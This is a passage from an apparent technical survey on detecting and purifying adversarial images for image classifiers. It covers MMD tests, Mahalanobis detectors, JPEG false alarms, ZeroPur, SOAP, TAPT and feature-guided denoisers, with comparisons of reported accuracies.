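where κ and q are Gaussian kernels, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and φ(x) is the output of the pooling layer just before the class scores. In a ResNet-18, that layer averages each of the last block's feature maps over its positions, so φ(x) is a list of 512 channel means. The kernel q compares the images directly, and together with w it ensures that the MMD is zero only for equal distributions.

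The tester tunes w and the two bandwidths on 500 clean and 500 suspect images by maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, then runs the test on other images from the same sources. To allow for dependence, the test uses the wild bootstrap instead of shuffling. This method multiplies the observations by random weights that are correlated from one observation to the next.

The power of the test depends heavily on the size of the sets. With n images in each, it is approximately

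power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/s − r/(√n · s) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s measures the noise in the estimate and r is the threshold for raising an alarm. If MMD²/s were 0.1 and r/s were 5 (invented values), the power would be 98% with 500 images per set but only 50% with 50.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with sets of 500 images, averaging over 100 random subsets and repeating the process 20 times. With perturbations limited to 8/255, SAMMD had more power than every other valid test against all six attacks, including PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner, and it remained more powerful at perturbation limits from 6/255 to 20/255. Its false alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also worked well with sets of 10 to 100 images when the attacker had used a ResNet-34 and the tester took features from a ResNet-18,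 or the other way round.

When the attacker also tried to hide the shift by reducing the test statistic, the share of images that fooled the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 61.34%. The test still detected sets of these images. The tester had an advantage because the attacker had to target a fixed kernel, while the tester could retune the kernel afterwards on the suspect images.

So attacks shift the distribution of features, and the early failures came from the choice of kernel and features. But a purifier usually has to work on one image at a time, and it has no set of 500 attacked images for tuning its distance.

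### A shift in a batch may be invisible in one image

Suppose a channel's mean has a standard deviation of 1 across clean images and 0.8 across attacked ones, with the same centre for both (again, invented figures). With 500 images of each kind, the two estimated standard deviations would differ by about five standard errors, so a test would almost never miss the shift. With one image of each kind, the attacked image would tend to look more typical than the clean one, so the best guess is that the image nearer the centre is the attacked one. That guess would be right only 57% of the time.

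A shift of the whole distribution would be easier to see in one image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, found such a shift in the features of diffusion models rather than in a classifier's layers. They added increasing amounts of noise to each image and used the diffusion model to estimate the score at every noise level. The score is the direction in pixel space that raises the image's log-probability fastest. They averaged these estimates to get the image's feature vector.

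They then computed the MMD between 500 clean reference images and one other image at a time. For a single image x, the formula becomes

MMD² = k(x, x) + constant − 2 × mean of k(x, r)

where r runs over the reference images and the constant depends only on them. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so this distance simply ranks images by their average similarity to the reference set.

Zhang and colleagues plotted histograms of the distance for 500 new clean images, 500 images from a generative model and 500 images attacked with PGD at 4/255. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the generated images were about as close to the reference set as the clean ones, while the attacked images were much further away. This is good evidence that a single attacked image can have unusual features. However, a diffusion model learns to recognise small amounts of noise, so its features may be unusually sensitive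 to perturbations. They also did not test photographs with harmless changes, such as compression or blur.

### Which layers shift most

In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the shift grows towards the end of the network, as one would expect, since an attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on the class scores. Gao and colleagues computed the MMD between clean and attacked images at five stages and found larger values in the last convolutional block than in the three earlier stages. The pooling layer after it had the largest discrepancy, so they took their features from there. The values are hard to compare across layers, because a Gaussian kernel's MMD depends on the bandwidth and the number of features.

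More recent measurements come from deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fake. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) generated fake faces and attacked them with PGD at 2/255 so that twelve detectors would label them real. They then looked for traces of the attack at five depths of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that is part of one of the detectors.

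At each depth, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. Its reference statistics are the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix C, which together contain the same information as the Gram matrix and the means. An image with features f then gets the Mahalanobis distance

√( (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ) )

which counts a deviation as large if it is large relative to the usual variation in that direction.

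The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen comparison image. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the comparison images usually have larger distances. Each category had 100 images.

| DINOv2 layer | Against real photographs | Against unattacked fakes | Against JPEG copies of real photographs |
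|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.463 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| 19 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 23 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.981 |

Only the comparison with unattacked fakes isolates the effect of the perturbation. The other two columns compare generated faces with photographed ones, so a high value could mean only that the layer distinguishes fakes from photographs. In the comparison with unattacked fakes, the attack had a measurable effect at every depth, and the effect was weakest at the deepest layer, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found in ResNet-18. The two studies used different networks, perturbation budgets and distance measures, and neither establishes which layers a purifier should correct.

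### JPEG compression can look like an attack

Harmless changes also shift features, sometimes by more than an attack does. Kim and colleagues took the last features before the output of two deepfake detectors and computed their Mahalanobis distances from fitted Gaussians. When they compared attacked images with real photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 80, the JPEG was further from the Gaussians in 82% of pairs for one detector and 93% for the other (AUROCs of 0.182 and 0.072). The distance also did little to separate attacked images from all the other images together, with AUROCs of 0.515 and 0.427.

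Kim and colleagues had the same trouble with a method that fitted no Gaussians. It cropped each image in three ways, recorded how much the outputs of eight detectors changed, and passed the resulting 24 numbers to a random forest. The method reached an AUROC of 0.981 in a pilot. But on the competition's test images, its false alarm rate depended on the JPEG quality, which they had to estimate from the visible compression blocks.

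| Estimated JPEG quality | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 6.7% |

In a check on twenty real images, harmless JPEG compression at quality 70 changed the detectors' outputs in almost the same pattern as an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 would be an identical pattern). The similarity was 0.674 for strong blur and 0.642 for Poisson noise, the kind of grain a camera produces in low light. The attack may partly explain the JPEG result, because Kim and colleagues simulated JPEG compression while computing the perturbations so that the perturbations would survive it.

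Heavy compression can also remove the evidence. Their final method applied a 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and measured how much a detector's output changed. With the best of six detectors, the AUROC on uncompressed images ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on their source. For face swaps it was about 0.85 at JPEG quality 95, 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than guessing.

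Gao and colleagues found a related problem in 2021 with two tests that used features from well-known adversarial image detectors, one of them based on Mahalanobis distance. Both tests raised false alarms on clean images far more than 5% of the time, which Gao and colleagues attributed to the features reacting to any perturbation.

Purification is easier than detection because a purifier does not have to distinguish attacked images from unusual but harmless ones, such as JPEGs. Removing compression artefacts along with perturbations is harmless if the label stays correct. However, the purifier risks changing a compressed photograph more than an attacked one if the compressed photograph starts further from the reference statistics. Measuring clean accuracy only on pristine benchmark images would not reveal this.

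### Reference statistics can fail on new images

In the pilot, Kim and colleagues solved the JPEG problem by combining the distances from all five DINOv2 layers with logistic regression. This separated attacked images from real photographs, unattacked fakes and JPEG copies with an AUROC of 1.000. They then refitted the Gaussians on a larger collection that included the competition's 24,404 test images. The refitted detector flagged none of the test images and missed all 1,002 attacked images that the team had made.

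The immediate cause was a change of scale. The average Mahalanobis distance rose from 224 in the pilot to 1,514 after refitting, so the boundary learned by the logistic regression no longer applied. Cross-validation still gave an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that a perfect score on one collection doesn't guarantee a good score on another. None of the five remedies tried, including rescaling each feature and using ratios of distances, recovered more than 4.4% of the study's own attacked images.

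Kim and colleagues attribute the larger distances in the full collection to its broader covariance. This explanation is incomplete, because a broader Gaussian would by itself make distances smaller. The pilot's small size may matter more. A hundred images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for features with hundreds of dimensions, so the fit relied on shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix. Shrinkage raises the estimated variance in directions where images hardly vary, and this shortens distances in those directions. With thousands of images the fit needs less shrinkage, and the distances grow.

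A purification method that stops at a fixed distance, or balances the distance against the amount of change to the pixels, could behave quite differently if the scale of the distance changes. A method that only follows the sign of the gradient is unaffected by a uniform rescaling, but it still needs reference images that resemble the ones it will receive, including in how heavily they have been compressed.

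## How can an image be moved towards clean statistics at test time?

The most direct way to use feature statistics is to turn them into a loss and run gradient descent on the pixels, as PGD does, but in the opposite direction. No published purifier appears to do this with a Gram, kernel or moment loss and report the resulting accuracy, although all the parts exist. The losses come from style transfer, the steps and budget from attacks, and two published purifiers, SOAP and ZeroPur, run the same kind of optimisation with other losses.

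### An algorithm built from known parts

The purifier receives an image x₀, which an attacker may have altered.

1. Before deployment, the defender chooses one or more intermediate layers and stores reference statistics for each, such as a Gram matrix divided by the number of positions.
2. A forward pass gives the image's features at those layers. The loss L is the weighted sum of the distances between their statistics and the reference statistics.
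3. A backward pass gives ∇L, the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. The purifier takes a step, x(new) = Π[ x(old) − α · sign(∇L) ], where Π returns each value to the legal range and to within a purification budget of x₀.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stopping rule applies, and the classifier then labels the result.

Apart from the minus sign, this differs from PGD in that the loss needs no label and the budget is centred on the received image rather than the clean one. If the attacker raised a pixel value by 8 and the purifier can change it by up to 10, the purified value can differ from the original by as much as 18.

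The alignment attacks of Gao and colleagues use nearly the same algorithm, but with a photograph of the target class as the reference. Their only other addition is momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step.

For style transfer, Li and colleagues gave equal weight to five layers of VGG-19, from the first block to the last. They started from a random image and stopped when an iteration changed the result by less than 0.5%, or after 1,000 iterations. To preserve the layout, they added a content loss, the squared difference between the new image's feature maps and the original photograph's at one layer. A purifier could add the same loss, but it has only the image it received to compare against, so a strong content loss would preserve the attack as well.

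More steps aren't always better. *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation* (2019) describes a related experiment in which an untrained network learned to reproduce a single attacked image. The network's output first approached the clean image, and a ResNet-50 classifying it returned to its original prediction. With further training, the output moved towards the attacked image. Optimizing a statistics loss has a different target, but it can also go too far, removing first the perturbation and then the features that distinguish the picture from the reference.

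### One step with a Gram loss

Let A be the reference Gram matrix and let the loss be the squared Gram difference, L = Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)², with G = FFᵀ. (This is also a kernel distance, for the reasons given earlier.)

A single feature value F_kp, for channel k at position p, affects only row k and column k of G. Raising it by a tiny amount t changes G_kj and G_jk by t·F_jp each, and changes the diagonal entry G_kk by 2t·F_kp. Squaring contributes a factor of 2, and the symmetry of G contributes another, so

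∂L/∂F_kp = 4 Σ_j (G_kj − A_kj) F_jp

or, for all the features at once,

∇L = 4(FFᵀ − A)F

The usual style loss divides L by 4N²M², so its gradient is (FFᵀ − A)F/(N²M²). The division does not affect a purifier that uses one layer and only the sign of the pixel gradient. With several layers, it affects each layer's weight in the total gradient.

Take the image with a vertical edge at one position and a horizontal edge at the other. Its F is the identity matrix, so FFᵀ is too. Let the reference be the Gram matrix of the corner, in which every entry is 1. The calculation for one step of size 0.05 is:

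| Quantity | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| FFᵀ − A | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Gradient, 4(FFᵀ − A)F | 0, −4 | −4, 0 |
| New F | 1, 0.2 | 0.2, 1 |
| New FFᵀ | 1.04, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.04 |

The first step lowers the loss from 2 to 2 × 0.04² + 2 × 0.6², or about 0.72. A second step lowers it to about 0.28. A first step of 0.25 would have been too large, because it would set every feature to 1 and every Gram entry to 2, and raise the loss to 4.

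With many small steps, all four features approach 0.707, which corresponds to a fainter corner at both positions. The reference image had one full-strength corner and an empty position. Both sets of features have the same Gram matrix and therefore the same loss, so the result depends on the starting image.

### From the features back to the pixels

The purifier can't edit features directly. The backward pass converts the feature gradient into a pixel gradient with the chain rule:

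∂L/∂x_k = Σ_ip (∂L/∂F_ip)(∂F_ip/∂x_k)

Suppose that a small increase in one pixel's value raises the horizontal-edge response at the first position by 0.5 times as much and lowers the vertical-edge response at the second by 0.2 times as much (invented numbers). The derivative of the loss with respect to this pixel is (−4)(0.5) + (−4)(−0.2) = −1.2, which is negative, so the purifier raises the pixel's value.

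In this example, the two features that need to rise are both zero. If the layer produced those zeros by cutting off negative sums, their derivatives are zero too, because a tiny change to the pixels leaves them at zero. The other two features contribute no gradient either, so the purifier would never change the image, even though the loss is 2. Real layers have thousands of values, and some gradient almost always gets through, but a channel that is zero everywhere can't be activated this way. Reading the features before the cut-off avoids the problem, but the Gram matrix then discards their sign.

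Changing the pixels also can't move every feature independently, because a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. A step that would cut the loss by two thirds if applied directly to the features may therefore cut it by much less when applied through the pixels.

### What should the image move towards?

The choice of reference is the hardest part of the design. Every substitute for the missing clean original has its own problem.

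Average statistics over a whole dataset are easy to obtain, and many classifiers already contain them, because batch normalisation layers store the mean and variance of each channel over the training images. *Source Free Domain Adaptation with Image Translation* (2020) uses these stored values as a reference when it trains a generator to translate images from a new source into the style of the training data. It compares them with the statistics of a batch, so individual images can differ from the average as long as their differences cancel out. A purifier that handles one image at a time instead pulls each image towards the average.

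Moving an image's statistics towards the clean average can erase content along with the attack. Suppose a clean photograph's statistics lie 10 units from the average, and the attack shifts them 1 unit at right angles to the line between the two. Moving straight towards the average shrinks both distances by the same proportion, so halving the attack's shift also halves the photograph's own difference from the average.

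A possible remedy is to divide each deviation by its usual variance, as the Mahalanobis distance does. If clean photographs have a standard deviation of 10 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, the pull is 10/10² = 0.1 on the content's deviation of 10 and 1/0.5² = 4 on the attack's deviation of 1. This fails if attacked images lie unusually close to the average, as they tended to in the robust network that Wang and colleagues measured.

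An average for the correct class would preserve more of the content, but choosing it requires the label that purification is meant to recover. Using the classifier's own prediction fails on a successfully attacked image, because the prediction is wrong and the purifier would pull the image further into the wrong class. Running the purifier once per class and keeping the closest match avoids this, but it takes 1,000 runs on ImageNet and relies on the distance to identify the correct class.

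A stored clean photograph has realistic statistics, but it may belong to the wrong class. Gao and colleagues' attack shows how much damage this could do. For random target classes, they report how often a perturbation fooled a second network, both among all images and among those that had already fooled the first network. Dividing the overall rate by the conditional rate gives a rough success rate on the first network, where a purifier would operate. With the quadratic kernel, this success rate is about 77% for DenseNet-121, 50% for ResNet-50 and 26% for Inception-v3. However, the attack had a larger budget than most purifiers use, and it deliberately chose photographs far from the original.

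The remaining option is to make a reference from the received image. A blurred copy has the right content in the right places, and blurring weakens fine perturbations but doesn't remove them. In *ZeroPur*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) blurred CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255, and a ResNet-18 labelled only 29.93% of the blurred copies correctly. Blurring also reduced clean accuracy from 93.10% to 76.35%.

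### The closest published defence changes prompts, not pixels

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a defence for the image-labelling model CLIP, matches layer statistics to a stored average at test time, but it adjusts CLIP's prompts rather than the image. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". The prompts are short lists of learned numbers that accompany the image and the captions as extra input.

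For each test image, TAPT makes randomly altered views, such as crops, and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It computes the mean and variance of every layer's output across these views and compares them with stored ImageNet statistics. It then takes a single gradient step on the prompts, and resets them before the next image or batch. The stored statistics come in two sets, the first computed with ordinary prompts and the second with adversarially trained prompts, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them. According to Wang and colleagues, relying on the first set may reduce robustness, and relying on the second may reduce clean accuracy.

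The variances may not be comparable, though. One is the spread among views of a single photograph, and the other appears to be the spread among different photographs, which should be larger.

Across eleven datasets, TAPT raised CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack by at least 48.9 percentage points. It beat fixed, adversarially trained prompts by at least 36.6 points on average. TAPT starts from prompts of that kind, so the second figure better measures what the test-time step adds. But that step also minimises the entropy of the averaged prediction, which favours views that agree, so the gain can't all be attributed to matching statistics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TAME* that a successor, which mixes several prompts for each image, reached 54.1% and 49.1% under AutoAttack with two versions of CLIP. In both papers the attacker knows the model's weights and perturbs the image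 before the tuning begins, so these results are best read as accuracy against attacks that don't account for the defence.

### ZeroPur uses blurred copies as a guide

ZeroPur changes the image's pixels without a stored reference or any training beyond the classifier's own. It uses blurring only to find a direction, then moves the image in that direction in two stages.

The first stage is called Guided Shift. It adds a little random noise to the received image and then repeats these steps ten times:

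1. Blur the current image.
2. Run the current image and its blurred copy through the classifier, up to the features just before the class scores.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the similarity, then return it to the purification budget and the legal range.

Each round blurs the updated image, so the target changes too. On CIFAR-10, both the image and its blurred copy became more similar to the clean original over the rounds.

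The second stage, Adaptive Projection, starts again from the received image. At each of several layers, it computes two differences:

u_g = features after Guided Shift − features of the received image

u_p = features of the current image − features of the received image

It then runs 50 steps to increase the inner product of u_g and u_p, averaged over the layers. Because u_g and u_p are complete feature maps, the inner product preserves layout, which a Gram loss does not. The inner product also has no fixed endpoint. If u_g were (2, 1), u_p = (2, 1) would score 5 and u_p = (4, 2) would score 10. The image can therefore move well past the result of the first stage, until the budget or a penalty stops it.

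The penalty, which is meant to protect clean images, is the distance between the current and received images, measured with the classifier's normalised features. The pull along u_g grows with the length of u_g, while the penalty resists with roughly constant force because the distance is not squared. An image that Guided Shift hardly moved should therefore stay where it is. This works only if Guided Shift moves attacked images further than clean ones.

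The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly by a ResNet-18 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues attacked the classifiers without the defence, using the two PGD variants from AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the robust accuracies are for attacks that don't take the defence into account.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
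|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 76.35 | 29.93 | 49.46 | 20.65 | 71.29 | 60.35 |
| Guided Shift only | 49.56 | 58.82 | 30.42 | 34.35 | 63.38 | 65.72 |
| Both stages | 92.56 | 69.62 | 52.45 | 41.42 | 71.88 | 67.09 |

Guided Shift alone greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 it causes the classifier to mislabel half of them. The second stage restores nearly all of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the undefended classifier scores 93.10%, but not on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy falls from 71.58% to 52.45%. If the undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong, ZeroPur improves overall accuracy once about one image in 130 is attacked on CIFAR-10, or nearly a third of images on CIFAR-100.

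On ImageNet, blurring alone achieves most of the 67.09% robust accuracy. The full method adds less than seven points, so the result is weaker evidence for moving features towards clean statistics than it first appears.

ZeroPur needs no training, but its robust accuracy also depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. With the same blur, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.20% for a ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation, 69.62% with random crops and flips, and 83.84% when the training images also had altered colours and contrast. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the last network's greater tolerance of blurred images, which matters because a blurred copy is a useful guide only if the classifier can still recognise it.

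ZeroPur's budget is another weak point, because Liu and colleagues set it to 1.25 times the attacker's budget, which a real defender wouldn't know. Against an attack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.27% with a purifier budget of 8/255, 65.96% with 16/255, and only 34.71% with 4/255, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

On one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, ZeroPur purified 29.81 CIFAR images per second with a ResNet-18 and 3.97 with the larger WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, it purified 2.04 images per second, or about half a second per image. Adaptive Projection took around 90% of the time. ZeroPur is fast for a purifier, though slow compared with a classifier. MimicDiffusion, a diffusion-based method, needs 156 seconds per ImageNet image on a newer card.

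Liu and colleagues also tried two attacks that take account of the defence. The first added a term to PGD's loss that made an image's features resemble those of its blurred copy, so that Guided Shift would have nothing to follow. It did no better than ordinary PGD. The second, the identity version of BPDA, lowered the standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.62% to 39.48%. The failure of the first attack is therefore only weak evidence that ZeroPur is robust.

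### SOAP learns a loss that needs no reference

An earlier method, SOAP (self-supervised online adversarial purification), avoids the reference problem in a different way. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained each classifier on a second task that requires no labels. The two tasks share most of the network, so an attack that disrupts the features for classification should disrupt the second task too. The purifier can then use the second task's loss in place of the classification loss, which it can't compute without the true label.

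They used three such tasks:

- In data reconstruction, a decoder rebuilds the image from its features, and the loss is the squared error. They used this only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.
- In rotation prediction, the network sees four copies of an image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and has to identify each rotation.
- In label consistency, the loss is the squared difference between the class scores of two versions of an image, such as the original and a flipped, cropped copy.

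At test time, SOAP runs PGD in reverse, changing the image to lower the second task's loss while keeping the network fixed. It takes five steps, each changing a CIFAR pixel value by up to 4/255. A few large steps worked better than many small ones, which tended to get stuck close to the attacked image.

Unlike ZeroPur, SOAP doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's budget. It tries a range of purification budgets on each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises the loss. On average, the loss stopped falling at a budget slightly above the attacker's.

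Shi and colleagues tested SOAP on CIFAR against a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, computed without taking the purifier into account. The table shows the harm caused by the extra training task separately from the harm caused by purification.

| Dataset and network | Second task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, joint training | Clean, after purification | PGD, after purification |
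|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Label consistency | 90.54 | 86.36 | 84.07 | 51.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Rotation | 90.54 | 73.64 | 71.97 | 38.53 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | Label consistency | 95.13 | 93.40 | 91.89 | 53.58 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | Rotation | 95.13 | 88.68 | 90.94 | 51.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Label consistency | 65.56 | 57.86 | 52.91 | 27.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Rotation | 65.56 | 40.47 | 35.21 | 11.73 |
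| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28 | Label consistency | 78.16 | 74.04 | 61.01 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28 | Rotation | 78.16 | 60.33 | 60.80 | 22.00 |

Most of the loss in accuracy on clean images usually came from the extra task, not from the purifier. The main exception is label consistency with the wide network on CIFAR-100, where purification lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. Joint training alone gave little protection, since no network in the table exceeded 9% accuracy under PGD before purification.

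The budget rule leaves room for improvement. When Shi and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best budget for each image, the ResNet-18 with label consistency reached 94.06% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.29% under PGD. A real defender would not have these labels, but the result shows that a better choice of budget could raise both accuracies.

Comparisons between SOAP and ZeroPur need care because SOAP's reported robust accuracy varies with the attack. Liu and colleagues list the same clean accuracy for SOAP on CIFAR-10 as the original paper, 84.07%, but they list a robust accuracy of 66.62% under AutoAttack, while the original paper reports 51.42% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, but when an attack ignores the purifier, its strength against the classifier alone doesn't determine how easily the purifier can undo it. SOAP also did much better against the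 Carlini-Wagner attack than against PGD, at 73.95%, probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves images only just inside the wrong class.

Shi and colleagues call the extra computation at test time "practically negligible" for each image, but they give no timings. Five steps of rotation prediction require 20 forward and 20 backward passes, because each step processes four copies of the image, while an undefended classifier needs one forward pass. SOAP also repeats the five steps for every budget it tries.

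They also designed an attack that tries to fool the classifier while keeping the second task's loss low. It was no more effective than ordinary PGD. However, like the first of ZeroPur's two tests, this attack never runs the purifier. Croce and colleagues later re-tested defences of this type with stronger attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to train the classifier on a second task. The method trains only a small two-layer network, which supplies the loss, so it works with existing classifiers. Liu and colleagues list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 67.15% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, close to ZeroPur's 68.60%, but only 31.32% on ImageNet, where simple blurring reached 60.35%.

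## Can a purifier be trained in advance to match clean features?

ZeroPur and SOAP run a new optimisation for every image. A defender can instead train a network P once to turn attacked images into purified ones. Purifying an image then takes a single pass through P. Training in advance also solves the reference problem, because the defender makes each attacked training image from a clean one, which can serve as the reference.

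Let x_i be a clean training image, x_i′ its attacked version and f(x) the features of an image at some layer. A paired loss compares each output with its own original:

L = Σ_i ‖f(P(x_i′)) − f(x_i)‖

A distribution loss compares a batch of outputs with a batch of clean images, for example by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

L = MMD²( {P(x_1′), …, P(x_n′)}, {x_1, …, x_n} )

Suppose a feature is 0.2 for a clean cat and 0.8 for a clean dog, and the purifier's outputs swap the two values. The paired loss is 1.2, but the distribution loss is zero because the overall set of values is unchanged. The paired loss is therefore safer for preserving labels, but the defender can still compute a distribution loss after deployment, without the clean originals.

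### Small errors grow inside the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) developed the best-known purifier with a paired feature loss after an earlier denoiser failed. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, they first trained a network to bring the pixels of attacked images close to the originals. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again, with side connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. For training, they attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs in seven ways, using FGSM or a multi-step version of it, at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

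The denoiser removed most of the perturbation and restored almost no labels. At a budget of 16/255, it cut the average pixel distance from the clean image by 62%, yet the accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, went from 14.4% to 13.8%. To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer l,

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where x̂ is the denoised image. They averaged it over 30 images. The error that remained after denoising grew from layer to layer, and near the class scores it was almost as large as the error from the original attack. Random noise caused a much smaller error there.

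They kept the network and the data but moved the loss to the top of the classifier. One version compares the features of the last convolutional layer, and another compares the class scores before the softmax. For comparison, they trained a denoiser on the classification loss, which requires true labels. The table shows the percentage of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly. None of the attacks was designed to account for the denoiser.

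| What the training loss compares | Clean | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Last convolutional features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Class scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
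| Prediction and true label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Only the loss differs between these denoisers, so the increase from 13.8% to 67.4% is good evidence that matching features works better than matching pixels against this kind of attack. The last three rows have similar results, which suggests that comparing images at the intermediate layer is convenient but not essential.

The denoiser that matched class scores produced images that were further from the originals, pixel for pixel, than the attacked images were. It tended to subtract more than the whole perturbation, and it added other changes that helped the classifier. These changes also helped with classes and a network not used in training. A denoiser trained on 750 ImageNet classes gave 65.7% accuracy on the other 250 at 16/255, and one trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with the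 ResNet itself (71.7% against 72.9%). A version with feature losses won the NIPS 2017 defence contest, ahead of 106 other teams.

### An ordinary attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to zero

Liao and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious, meaning unaware of the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of 4/255, their attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% and always produced the wrong label the attacker chose. At the same budget, the attacks that ignored the denoiser had left accuracy at about 75%.

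The attack did not need BPDA or averaging over noise, because the denoiser is an ordinary network without randomness and the attacker can compute exact gradients through it. The result also shows a weakness in the training data, which contained only perturbations aimed at classifiers. A denoiser followed by a classifier is a longer network with its own adversarial images, and the denoiser was not trained on these.

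Athalye and Carlini go further and argue that security against oblivious attackers has no practical value, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker may know about the defence and lacks only its parameters.

### Training on distorted features instead of wrong labels

The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, also uses a paired loss but gets its training attacks from a different source. The perturbations do not aim at a wrong label. They maximise the distance between the features of the attacked image and those of the clean one, at one layer of a fixed VGG network:

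maximise Δ(x, x′) = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖, with every pixel change at most ε

The attack starts by adding random noise, since the distance is zero when the two images are identical, and then takes signed gradient steps like PGD. It needs no labels. Naseer and colleagues chose the third convolutional layer in VGG's third block because perturbations made there fooled other networks most often. They suggest that earlier layers capture only low-level patterns and that later ones are too specific to VGG's classes. Distorting several layers at once required much more computation but improved the attack's success rate only slightly.

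The purifier trains on 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its loss has three parts:

- The feature loss is the mean absolute difference between F(P(x′)) and F(x), with a weight of 1.
- The pixel loss is the straight-line distance between P(x′) and x, with a weight of 0.01.
- The adversarial loss is −log σ(C(P(x′)) − C(x)), with a weight of 0.005. C is a critic network that learns to score clean images above purified ones, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

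The adversarial loss is 0.69 if the critic gives both images the same score and 0.13 if it scores the purified image 2 points higher, so this term rewards realistic texture. The feature loss matters most. Without it, the purifier did not converge to anything useful, whereas removing the pixel loss made it only slightly worse. Unlike the U-Net, NRP has no direct connection from its input to its output, because such a connection could carry the perturbation through.

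The next table gives attack success rates as percentages, so lower is better. Naseer and colleagues used attacks with a budget of 16/255, computed on an ensemble of undefended classifiers.

| Attack | Representation guided denoiser | NRP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Multi-step FGSM with momentum | 38.6 | 10.1 |
| The same, with random changes to the input at each step | 57.7 | 11.4 |
| The same, with gradients that tolerate small shifts of the image | 82.6 | 31.9 |

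NRP's advantage is largest against the attacks that transfer best between networks, which fits the choice of training perturbations. However, the classifier used with NRP was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, so the results are not due to the purifier alone.

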